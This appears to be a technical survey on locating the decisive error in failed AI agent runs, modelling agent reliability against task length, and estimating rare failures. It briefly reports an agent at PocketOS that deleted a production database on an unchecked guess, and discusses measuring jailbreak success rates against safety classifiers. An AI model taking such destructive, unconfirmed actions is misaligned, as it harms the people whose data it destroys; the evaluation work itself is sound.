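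*CatchBench* (2026) lists other benchmarks with human labels, including AgentErrorBench (200 failed runs in household, research and shopping tasks) and CUAErrorBench (204 failed runs of agents that operate a computer). Both are about as small as Who&When because careful labeling is slow.

### Judges that read the log

The simplest method gives a language model the task and the whole log and asks which agent failed and at which step. One variant shows the model one step at a time until it labels a step as the decisive error. Another uses binary search, asking the model which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on, so a log of 64 steps takes six questions.

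All of these judges can mistake a consequence for the cause. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a plausible but wrong input to a tool can set off error messages and failed retries. A judge that scores each step separately tends to choose one of the retries, because they look worse than the step that caused them. The paper's solution uses a model's hidden activations, but most others use the text of the log.

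AgentRx generates constraints that a correct run should satisfy, checks the steps against them, and gives the confirmed violations to a judge model. For example, a constraint might require an agent to look up an order before refunding it. A developer can check such a violation independently. However, the check misses mistakes that break no constraint, and the wrong hypothesis that made the matplotlib run fail might well have been such a mistake.

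### Searching along dependencies

FALAT and DeFA trace how information passes from step to step. Before FALAT looks at the intermediate steps, a model uses the task, the agents' roles, their tools and the wrong final answer to write down how the work should have gone and what could go wrong. This is useful because the later steps in a run can all be consistent with an early mistake.

The model then summarizes the log at three levels of detail and picks out suspicious steps. It labels each pair of these steps by whether the later one builds on, repeats, corrects or ignores the earlier one, or introduces a new error. FALAT drops steps whose effects never reached the final answer, keeps at most three candidates, and judges whether fixing each one would have produced the right answer. Finally, it compares the chosen step with up to two steps on either side, to avoid accepting a plausible choice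 too quickly.

Rafi and colleagues compared FALAT with CHIEF, another method that reconstructs dependencies, using the same language models for both. With MiniMax 2.5, FALAT found the exact step in 46.0% of the automatically assembled teams' runs, compared with 37.3% for CHIEF, and in 25.9% of the Magentic-One runs, compared with 17.0% for CHIEF. The summaries contributed most to FALAT's accuracy. In a test with GPT-5.4-Mini, removing them lowered accuracy on the automatically assembled teams' runs from 42.0% to 31.7%.

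DeFA works in a similar way:

1. A model infers the log's conventions, such as how to match a tool's result with the request for it, and a program links the matching steps.
2. If the log is long, DeFA divides it into segments. The model reads one segment in full alongside summaries of the others, and records which steps used information from earlier ones.
3. The model lists suspicious steps, then traces where each error came from and whether later steps adopted, amplified or corrected it.
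4. A last query compares the candidates. It asks whether a correct alternative was feasible at each one and whether that alternative would have led to success.

In one Who&When run, the agents had to count the films that two top-ten lists had in common. A web-browsing agent retrieved one of the lists at step 12, an assistant compared the two at step 16, and the answer at step 19 was five instead of six. DeFA linked the three steps and found that the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, was in the list from step 12 but not in the comparison at step 16. It therefore chose step 16 as the cause of the failure, as the human experts had.

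Neither method reruns anything. Whether a correction would have saved the run is the model's opinion, based on the log.

### How the methods compare

Accuracies from different papers are rarely comparable, because the choice of language model matters so much. Deng and colleagues ran eight methods on all 184 Who&When runs with the same models. The results for six of them with the model GLM-5.2 are below. (ErrorProbe traces back from visible symptoms, and a group of agents then proposes and checks explanations.)

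| Method | Exact step | Within 1 step | Within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| One step at a time | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |
| AgentRx | 38.6% | 51.6% | 67.9% |
| ErrorProbe | 43.5% | 51.6% | 65.2% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

DeFA also found the exact step most often with two other models, in 48.9% and 50.0% of runs. The comparison did not include FALAT, so it is unclear whether DeFA or FALAT is better. Deng and colleagues developed DeFA themselves, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

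DeFA's advantage shrinks quickly if near misses count. The judge that reads the whole log chose the exact step in 33 runs and missed by one step in another 53. When any answer within three steps counted as correct, it nearly matched DeFA, and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro it scored higher, at 72.8% to 69.0%. This simpler method may be good enough for a person debugging a run, who will look at the neighboring steps anyway, but a program that automatically replaces the chosen step needs the exact one.

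DeFA makes errors both in narrowing a run to its final candidate steps and in choosing among them. The human-labeled step was among the candidates in 83.2% of runs, and when it was, DeFA chose it in the last query about 63% of the time. The links between steps matter most for that choice. When Deng and colleagues left them out of the last query but kept the same candidates, overall accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

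Long runs, where developers most need help, remain difficult. In runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the exact step that caused the failure only 17.2% of the time, though this is well above chance, which is at most about 3%.

### Injected errors

Researchers can avoid the cost and ambiguity of human labels by creating failures whose cause is known. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 such failed runs. To make each one, its developers replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, injected an error, and let the run continue. *ReCast* (2026) explains that they kept only the runs that then failed.

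Such a label has a firmer causal basis than an expert's reading of a log, but it can still be wrong. If an agent fails in 20% of continuations from some point even without an injected error, a harmless injection there will pass the filter one time in five. The developers would also have to run continuations from the unaltered beginning to exclude these cases. Artificial errors can also leave traces, so *BLADE* (2026) removed from the files information that revealed where the errors were injected.

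Models find the exact step much more often on this benchmark than on Who&When. Deng and colleagues tested 300 of its text runs with GLM-5.2. The judge that reads the whole log scored 69.7%, compared with 17.9% on Who&When, and DeFA scored 80.3%, compared with 52.7%. *CoEvo-RSI* left out the single-agent runs because attribution on them was nearly perfect. The gap may be partly due to injected errors being easier to spot than natural ones, to the benchmark accepting more than one answer for some runs, or to errors in the human labels of Who&When. A score of 80% on injected errors does not mean that a method will explain 80% of an agent's natural failures.

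### Training a model to find the step

Zhang and colleagues trained AgenTracer-8B, a small model that identifies the decisive step in a log, on both natural and injected failures. They collected runs from six multi-agent systems. For each failed run, they used an analyzer model to propose a correction for each step in order, and let the agents continue from each correction. They labeled the first step whose correction led to success as the decisive one. For successful runs, they damaged randomly chosen steps until one caused a failure. This produced more than 2,000 labeled runs. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, with rewards for identifying the right agent and the right step.

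The labels will sometimes mark too early a step as the cause. The procedure tries one correction per step and stops at the first success, which, by the arithmetic above, will sometimes happen by luck. The analyzer also sees the correct answer. It is instructed to fix only the local error without revealing the solution, but any hint in its correction makes an early step more likely to pass the test.

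Rafi and colleagues quote Who&When results for AgenTracer-8B and Claude Sonnet 4. AgenTracer-8B found the exact step in 37.3% of the automatic teams' runs and 20.7% of the Magentic-One runs. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 38.8% and 18.9% just by reading the log. The difference on Magentic-One is one run out of 58. Matching a much larger model is still useful because the smaller one is cheaper to run on every failure.

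Training on artificial errors does not always transfer to natural ones. Using Qwen3.5-9B throughout, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues compared StepFinder, a classifier trained on deliberately corrupted runs, with several prompting methods. On the automatic teams' runs, StepFinder found the exact step 15.9% of the time, while a judge given the whole log found it 17.5% of the time and ErrorProbe 39.7%.

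### Replacing a step and running on

CausalFlow applies the counterfactual definition most directly. For every step of a failed run, a model proposes three small corrections. CausalFlow inserts each one, redoes the later steps, and flags the step if any attempt succeeds. If several corrections work, it keeps the one that changes the text least. Bonagiri and colleagues tested CausalFlow on arithmetic problems, programming tasks, difficult web searches and medical research on the web. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%).

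| Task | Failed runs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 330 | 52.4% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 488 | 41.2% |
| Web search (SealQA Hard) | 146 | 21.9% |
| Medical browsing (MedBrowseComp) | 335 | 44.5% |

(The counts for programming contain an error somewhere, since the 488 failures and 523 successes add up to more than the stated total of 947.)

The 42.7% overstates what the method can do. On the two web benchmarks, CausalFlow used a model to predict whether the corrected run would succeed instead of actually running the agent again. These predictions account for about a third of all repairs. In a manual check of a sample, 90.9% of the predicted repairs were right on the search tasks and 86.2% on the medical ones.

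The model that proposed the corrections also had the right answer, with instructions not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues removed the answer, the repair rate on the search tasks fell by 21 percentage points from 21.9%, so almost all of those repairs seem to have depended on it. Many failures on these tasks happened because the agent never found the information it needed, and the only way to correct a step in such cases may be to supply that information. On programming tasks, where tests can check a repair, removing the answer did not lower the repair rate.

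The arithmetic result has another explanation. CausalFlow requires the agent to write its work as a structured series of steps, which made the agent worse at arithmetic. It failed 330 problems, while an agent that answered freely failed 157. CausalFlow then repaired 173 of the 330 failures, exactly as many as the extra structure had added.

Counting a step as responsible if any of three attempts succeeds also favors false positives. If the agent's later steps vary randomly and it would succeed in 20% of continuations even with the original action, a harmless step is counted as responsible 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). Running continuations with the original action would reveal this, but it requires more runs.

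### Should anyone look for a single cause?

Many accident researchers consider the search for a root cause a mistake. In their view, a serious accident in a well-protected system needs several faults at once, each necessary but none enough on its own. Investigators work back from the damage and call the point where they stop the root cause, but where they stop depends on what they expect to find or can fix. The error they choose also looks more obvious afterward than it did at the time.

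The deleted database at PocketOS fits this description. Besides the agent's unchecked guess, the loss depended on the access token, the missing confirmation request and the location of the backups. Changing any one of these might have prevented or greatly reduced the loss. Under the counterfactual definition, only the agent's guess counts as the cause, because the other faults were not steps in the run. An investigation that ended there would leave the other faults in place.

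In and colleagues think a failed agent run often has several reasonable explanations, and they rank its steps by how many experts or models identify each one as the cause. Combining models from different companies improved this ranking. On the hand-designed system, the best single model scored 0.44 and the best combination scored 0.50.

The usual reply is that a developer with a thousand failed runs cannot redesign everything, and a named step gives them a specific place to try a repair. Some evidence supports this. Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's diagnoses to Trace2Skill, which writes reusable instructions for agents based on their past runs. On 100 new spreadsheet tasks, agents with these instructions succeeded 6 to 15 percentage points more often than agents whose instructions came from Trace2Skill's own analysis of failures. Zhang and colleagues report gains of 4.8% to 14.2% when existing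 multi-agent systems received feedback from AgenTracer-8B.

These gains show that the diagnoses are useful, but a diagnosis can be useful even if a failure has more than one cause. A ranked list of steps might have worked as well or better. The best repair may also be somewhere other than the decisive step. At PocketOS, a better-informed agent would have avoided that one wrong guess, but requiring confirmation before every deletion could also stop wrong guesses that no one has seen yet.

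## How the risk of failure depends on the length of a task

Restarting a run shows an agent's chance of success from one particular state. A developer may also want to know how the failure rate across many runs changes with task length. For example, if an agent succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks, how often will it succeed at eight-hour tasks? The tools for this come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event such as a death or a breakdown.

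### Survival curves, hazard rates and unfinished runs

Let T be the step at which a run fails. The survival curve, S(t), is the probability that a run has not failed by the end of step t. The hazard rate, h(t), is the probability that it fails at step t, given that it has not failed before:

h(t) = P(T = t given T ≥ t) = (S(t − 1) − S(t)) / S(t − 1).

A run that survives t steps has survived each of them in turn, so

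S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

Many runs stop before any failure appears, perhaps because the budget ran out. Statisticians call these runs censored. Suppose 10 of 100 runs fail at step 5, the researchers stop 30 others after step 6, and 12 of the remaining 60 fail at step 8. Counting the 30 stopped runs as survivors gives a survival rate of 78%, and leaving them out gives 69%. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, counts each run until it fails or is stopped. It multiplies the share that survived step 5 (90/100) by the share that survived step 8 (48/60), which gives 72%.

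This is valid only if the stopped runs would have failed at the same rate as the others. A monitor that stops runs when they look bad violates that condition.

### A constant hazard gives an agent a half-life

If the hazard has the same value h at every step, then S(t) = (1 − h)ᵗ. Writing T50 for the length at which half of all runs succeed, this becomes

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50), where T50 = ln 2 / −ln(1 − h).

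With a hazard of 0.01 per step, T50 is 69 steps. It is a half-life, like that of radioactive atoms, because a run that has survived 69 steps has an even chance of surviving another 69. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds at half of one-day tasks should succeed at a quarter of two-day tasks.

Solving S(t) = p for t gives T50 × log₂(1/p), the task length at which an agent succeeds with probability p.

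| Required success rate | Length as a share of T50 | If T50 is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 99% | 1/69 | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 1 minute |

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that real agents roughly follow this model. The data came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had given agents 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each agent, they fitted a curve of the form

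P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^β),

where t is the time that a skilled person needs for the task and β sets how steeply success declines. METR calls T50 the agent's 50% time horizon.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the 0.32 predicted by a constant hazard, given such noisy data. A half-life curve also seemed to fit about as well overall as METR's curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord's explanation was that a long task is a chain of subtasks, the agent has to get every one right, and it seldom recovers from an error.

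Ord offered a constant hazard as a starting assumption and called for a formal test. Existing data already gave a reason to doubt it. Kwa and colleagues had found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard would make them only 3.1 times shorter.

### What human task length measures

The t in METR's curve is the time a task takes a human, not the agent's running time. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to do them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult a task the agent can do, measured in the labor of someone new to the project, not how long the agent can work unattended. Solving 1,000 separate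 one-hour problems counts as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task.

Ord's hazard is therefore a risk per minute of human work. To convert it into a risk per step, we need to know how many steps the agent takes. If an agent completes half of all two-hour tasks and needs 40 steps for each, its hazard is about 1.7% per step. If it needs 80 steps, the hazard is about 0.9% per step.

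Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI models and compared these estimates with how long the tasks take humans. Difficulty for the models hardly increased between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30 minutes. If the risk of failure per human minute were constant, an agent with a one-hour half-life would succeed at 98% of 2-minute tasks but only 71% of 30-minute tasks, so the risk cannot be constant over that range.

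The estimates of how long tasks take people are themselves uncertain. If a person gives up after three hours, the task evidently takes that person longer than three hours. The attempt is therefore a censored observation, but METR's average omits failed attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including them raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47% but changed the horizons' doubling time by less than 10%.

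### METR's later measurements

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 release (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take a person eight hours or more, but only 5 of those have measured human times. The strongest models soon reached the end of this range. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

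In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding.

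The choice of curve matters most for models whose time horizons are close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. Barry (2026), in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, fitted a range of curves to the results for Opus 4.6. Reasonable choices changed its 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. When Barry counted all of the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing a few odd failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

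### Does the hazard fall during a task?

The simplest alternative to a constant hazard is the Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ), where λ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls as the task goes on if k < 1, and rises if k > 1.

Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data in January 2026 and found k below 1 for every model. In February, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. Ord puts k at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans.

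The change matters most when high reliability is required. With k = 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon instead of 1/69. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, that is 37 seconds instead of 10 minutes. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concluded that nobody knows the 99% horizons. Measuring them directly would take many more short tasks, and measuring even rarer failures would require other methods.

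But the fitted k describes how success varies between tasks of different lengths, not how the risk of failure changes during a single run. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can also make the hazard seem to fall.

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks. Half are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.01 per step, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 0.10.

| Steps completed | Easy runs surviving | Hard runs surviving | Average hazard at the next step |
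|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 452 | 174 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 409 | 61 | 0.022 |
| 50 | 303 | 3 | 0.011 |

The average hazard falls by more than half in 20 steps, even though no individual run becomes safer, because the hard runs fail early and the runs still going are increasingly the easy ones. In this mixture, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 4.2 steps and 50% of the time on tasks of 17.4 steps. The ratio of these two lengths is 0.24, almost the same as the 0.25 that METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

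Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that whenever β in METR's curve is 1 or less, some mixture of constant hazards produces exactly the same curve, and so does some mixture of rising hazards. This condition holds exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards of different sizes, a Weibull fit gave k = 0.53.

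Errors in the human times have a similar effect. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. Some tasks labeled as long are therefore really short, and some labeled as short are really long, which flattens the curve and lowers the fitted k. So Hamilton's result is good evidence about the shape of the curve but weak evidence that agents become more reliable as they work.

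### What repeated runs add

METR runs each agent several times on every task, and these repetitions contain information that a single success rate lacks. If a task has a constant hazard λ per minute, one run succeeds with probability e^(−λt). Two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2λt), which is also the chance of surviving a task twice as long. Averaging over easy and hard tasks preserves this equality, as long as the mixture is the same at every length. So if all hazards are constant,

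P(two runs both succeed at length t) = P(one run succeeds at length 2t).

If hazards fall during a task, the length on the right must be greater than 2t. If they rise, it must be less.

If the hazard is constant, the 50% horizon for four successes out of four should be 4 times shorter than for one success in one run. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, which points toward rising hazards. Zhao's own tests found no model with a clearly falling hazard. In METR's older data, the five strongest models all showed clear signs of a rising hazard, even when Zhao paired only runs from different batches so that a fault shared within a batch could not affect both.

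The newer data are less clear. With runs from different batches, the result held for only three of five strong models. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks with measured human times, it held for none of ten models.

The hazard in this test could also rise because longer tasks involve harder kinds of work. Zhao has to assume that a two-hour task resembles the first two hours of a four-hour task. If longer tasks are harder in this way, success will drop faster than human time grows, even if nothing changes during a run.

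METR's description of GPT-5 makes this reading plausible. The model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent solved every task either always or never, Zhao's test would indicate an extremely steep rise in hazard, even though hazard describes chance failures and this agent would have none.

### Errors that lead to more errors, and recoveries

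A hazard can rise because an agent's mistakes stay in its context. Sinha, Arun and colleagues studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn, the model had to look up some words and add their numbers to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, yet accuracy per step declined as the run went on.

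A longer history alone might cause this. To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at a fixed later turn. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model made a new one, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models still showed it, but models that reasoned before answering were much less affected.

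Self-conditioning raises the risk of failure only if a run can survive its first error. As an invented example, suppose a run fails at its second error, and the chance of an error is 0.02 per step until the first one occurs. If the chance stays at 0.02 after that, 74% of runs survive 50 steps, compared with 45% if it rises to 0.10. The hazard is zero at step 1 in both cases, because failure takes two errors, but by step 20 it is 0.006 without self-conditioning and 0.017 with it.

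An agent's ability to recover from errors generally lowers the hazard but does not make it fall over time. An agent that catches three quarters of its errors at every stage has a quarter of the hazard of one that catches none, and about four times the half-life, but its hazard is still constant. The hazard falls only if the agent gets better at catching errors as it works, for example because it has written tests. Near a step limit the hazard can rise, because an agent with two steps left may notice an error but have no time to fix it.

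Ord suggested that better recovery might explain why humans do relatively well on long tasks. People in METR's data succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks. A constant hazard would then predict a success rate of about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord also noted that the data combine people of different ability, which would flatten the curve of success rate against task length, just as a mixture of tasks does.

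### Measuring the hazard within a task

The most direct test is to build the same kind of task at several lengths, as *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) does with generated tasks and 10,664 trajectories. It compares three shapes for the decline in success as tasks get longer: geometric (a constant hazard per step), linear, and a threshold at which success suddenly drops. The geometric shape fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The type of task affected the rate of decline almost as much as the choice of model.

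This is the best support for Ord's original idea, and the tasks are far more uniform than METR's. But the comparison could not have favored a falling hazard, because none of the three shapes has one. In the other combinations, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length and then failed. Mixing easy and hard tasks cannot explain that pattern, because the average hazard always falls when tasks with different constant hazards are mixed.

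Another approach is to estimate the hazard at every step of a conversation. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) records the first step at which an agent makes a "claim", which ends the episode, and treats agents that never do so as censored at step 20. Its statistical model is

ln(h(t) / (1 − h(t))) = αₜ + the effects of the model family and the experimental condition.

The formula has a separate term αₜ for each step, so the analyst doesn't have to choose the shape of the hazard curve in advance. However, it has no term for differences between agents of the same family under the same condition. Agents prone to claiming early leave the sample early, so a fall in αₜ could again come from a change in the mix of remaining agents. A rise would be stronger evidence of a change during the run, because these early exits tend to lower the average hazard.

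## Finding rare failures without running every branch

An analyst can estimate a hazard rate or a branch probability only if some runs fail. The worst failures, such as wiping a live database, might happen once in a million runs. Testers would probably never see one, but a product that handles millions of tasks a day would produce several. Pruning a tree by probability makes these failures even harder to find, because it removes the unlikely branches that contain them.

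### The cost of plain repetition

If an agent fails with a small probability p and the analyst runs it N times, the relative standard error of the estimate of p is about 1/√(pN). An error of 10% requires about 100 failures (pN = 100), which takes 100 million runs when p = 10⁻⁶. At five minutes per run, one machine would need about 950 years. For p = 10⁻⁹, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 10¹¹ runs.

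A smaller test that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety. If none of 1,000 runs fails, the upper 95% confidence limit for the failure probability p is still about 0.3%.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much a small test can miss. They gave language models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training). When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Llama-3.1-8B also looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 samples per request, but less safe after that.

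### Splitting

Splitting replaces one rare event with a chain of more common ones. The analyst chooses a measure of danger and a series of levels, the last of which is the failure itself. For an agent that might wipe a database, the first levels might be connecting to the live server and obtaining permission to delete. If every failing run passes through all k levels, then

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 given level 1) × … × P(level k given level k − 1).

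The procedure is as follows.

1. Run the agent N times from the start, and save a checkpoint whenever a run first reaches level 1.
2. Record the share of runs that reached it.
3. Start N continuations from randomly chosen checkpoints, with fresh random numbers, and save the ones that reach level 2.
4. Repeat up to the last level, then multiply the shares.

Suppose there are six levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.1, and 1,000 runs per level. The estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶, from 6,000 runs in total. The relative variance at each level is 0.9 / (0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. Under ideal conditions, the six variances add up to 0.054, and the square root gives a relative error of 23%. Plain repetition would need about 18.5 million runs for the same precision.

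| Probability of failure | Plain runs for a 10% error | Splitting runs for a 10% error (ideal) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 8,100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 million | 32,400 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 100 billion | 72,900 |

In practice the error is larger because the runs' outcomes are correlated. The 1,000 continuations at level 2 start from only about 100 checkpoints, and by level 6 all the surviving runs may descend from a handful of early ones. The analyst should therefore repeat the whole procedure several times and compare the results. Faulty checkpoints also distort the estimate more than usual, because their errors multiply. If an incomplete state lowers each of six conditional probabilities by 20%, the final estimate is just over a quarter of the correct value.

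The algorithm can set each new level from the scores of the current runs, so the analyst doesn't have to fix the levels in advance. It then shifts computation to the runs that have come closest to the rare event. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025) applies this adaptive version to pricing financial derivatives.

Reactor and spacecraft engineers have also tried to direct a simulator toward interesting branches. *A Guided Simulation Methodology for Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment of Complex Systems* (Hu, 2005) adds a planner and a scheduler. The planner contains the engineers' knowledge of what could go wrong. The scheduler chooses among the possible events at each branching point, favoring those that the engineers consider important and those expected to provide the most information, measured by the reduction in entropy. Hu applied the method to a model of a space shuttle's ascent,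 among other systems.

### Routes that the measure of danger misses

The ideal measure of danger is 1 − V, the probability of failure from the current state. But Yang and colleagues point out that its value at the start of a run is the probability the analyst is trying to estimate. Analysts therefore have to use a substitute, and a bad one can make them miss whole routes to failure.

Suppose an agent wipes a database with probability 10⁻⁶, and the analyst measures danger by how close the agent has come to running a delete command. Half of the losses come from such a command. In the other half, the agent shortens a retention period in a settings file without coming close to running a delete command, and a nightly job then deletes the data. These runs stay below level 1 until they fail, so the procedure never restarts them partway.

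The chance that any of the first 1,000 runs fails by the second route is 1,000 × 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one in 2,000. In the other 1,999 cases, the estimate is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the true value, and its calculated error looks normal. In the remaining case, one failure among 1,000 runs raises the estimate to about 0.001, a thousand times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but an analyst who runs the procedure ten times will almost certainly get ten similar answers that are all too low.

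In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) build the measure from examples instead of designing it by hand. To estimate how often a chatbot's users succeed with a jailbreak, they used the internal activations of a safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, to score how close each conversation came to known jailbreaks. When at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker, the estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the true error could be larger. The measure that worked best in their earlier test on images did worse on jailbreaks.

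Being close to known jailbreaks is not the same as being one. Wang and colleagues correct for this with labeled examples:

P(jailbreak) = P(close) × P(jailbreak given close) / P(close given jailbreak).

If the labeled examples leave out a kind of jailbreak, the last term will be too high and the estimate too low, so the correction can't be used to find kinds of jailbreak that nobody has seen.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested splitting on much rarer events, with probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. They used tiny language models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice. They measured danger as the gap between that token's score and the best competing score. They applied splitting to the model's activations, not to text, and checked the results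 against about 4.3 billion ordinary samples.

Parulekar and Liu's estimates were less biased than those of the strongest competing method, but they varied more from token to token. Their method draws activations from a distribution fitted to real ones, and some estimates were far too low where that distribution fit the tails poorly. The competing method tended to overestimate, so it scored better when they penalized underestimates heavily, as a safety auditor might.

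### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the analyst alters the agent so that it fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. Let P be the probability of a run under the original agent and Q its probability under the altered one. With N runs of the altered agent, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) × Σ wᵢFᵢ, where wᵢ = P(run i) / Q(run i),

and Fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased as long as the altered agent can produce every failing run that the original can.

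Suppose the original agent fails in one run out of 1,000 by skipping a check, and the altered agent skips it half the time but is otherwise identical. Each failure has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. The altered agent fails about 500 times in 1,000 runs, so the estimated failure rate is 500 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.001, which matches the original agent's rate. The relative error of this estimate is about 3%. Without the alteration, 1,000 runs would produce about one failure.

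Engineers use the same method on fault trees. In *Rare-Event Estimation for Dynamic Fault Trees*, Porotsky (2016) estimates the failure probability of a system with four components, each with at most a 0.1% chance of failing during the mission. A billion ordinary runs produced no failures, but raising those chances to about 50% and reweighting 100,000 runs gave an estimate of 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

An AI agent takes many more random decisions than a system of four components. If the analyst leaves the environment alone, the probabilities of its responses cancel and the weight becomes

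w = the product, over all steps, of P(aₜ₊₁ given hₜ) / Q(aₜ₊₁ given hₜ).

Small differences between the two agents accumulate in this product, even when they have nothing to do with the failure. Suppose that at every step, which for a language model means every token, the original agent chooses between two harmless wordings with equal probability, and the altered agent chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The average squared weight then grows by a factor of 0.25/0.6 + 0.25/0.4, or about 1.04, per step, and the number of runs needed grows roughly in proportion. After 10 steps the analyst needs 1.5 times as many runs, after 100 steps 59 times as many, and after 500 steps more than 700 million times as many.

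Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by changing the model as little as possible. They take the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless examples and add it to the activations while the model writes, which makes harmful answers more likely. They can switch back to the original model after the first part of an answer, so the remaining tokens don't change the weight. They can also mix the two models' probabilities at each token.

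The method gave about the same estimates as plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴. But it requires access to the model's weights, and the tests covered only single answers from models that do not reason first. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns but leave testing it to future work.

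Yang and colleagues instead train an altered copy of the model. One term of the training objective makes the event more likely, and another penalizes the copy for drifting from the original at any token. In their main test, the event was an unlikely token appearing anywhere in a text of up to 50 tokens. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in GPT-2 Small, the method needed about 1,100 weighted samples to get within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of repeated estimates, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. Even including training, the method used about 950 times less compute.

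The method saved far less computation on more complicated events. When three particular tokens had to appear in any order, it needed at best one-eleventh of the computation of plain sampling, and for the more common combinations, training used more computation than it saved. Yang and colleagues chose these artificial events because they could calculate the true probabilities. A run of an agent that uses tools can be thousands of times longer, and nobody has shown that the weights would stay stable.

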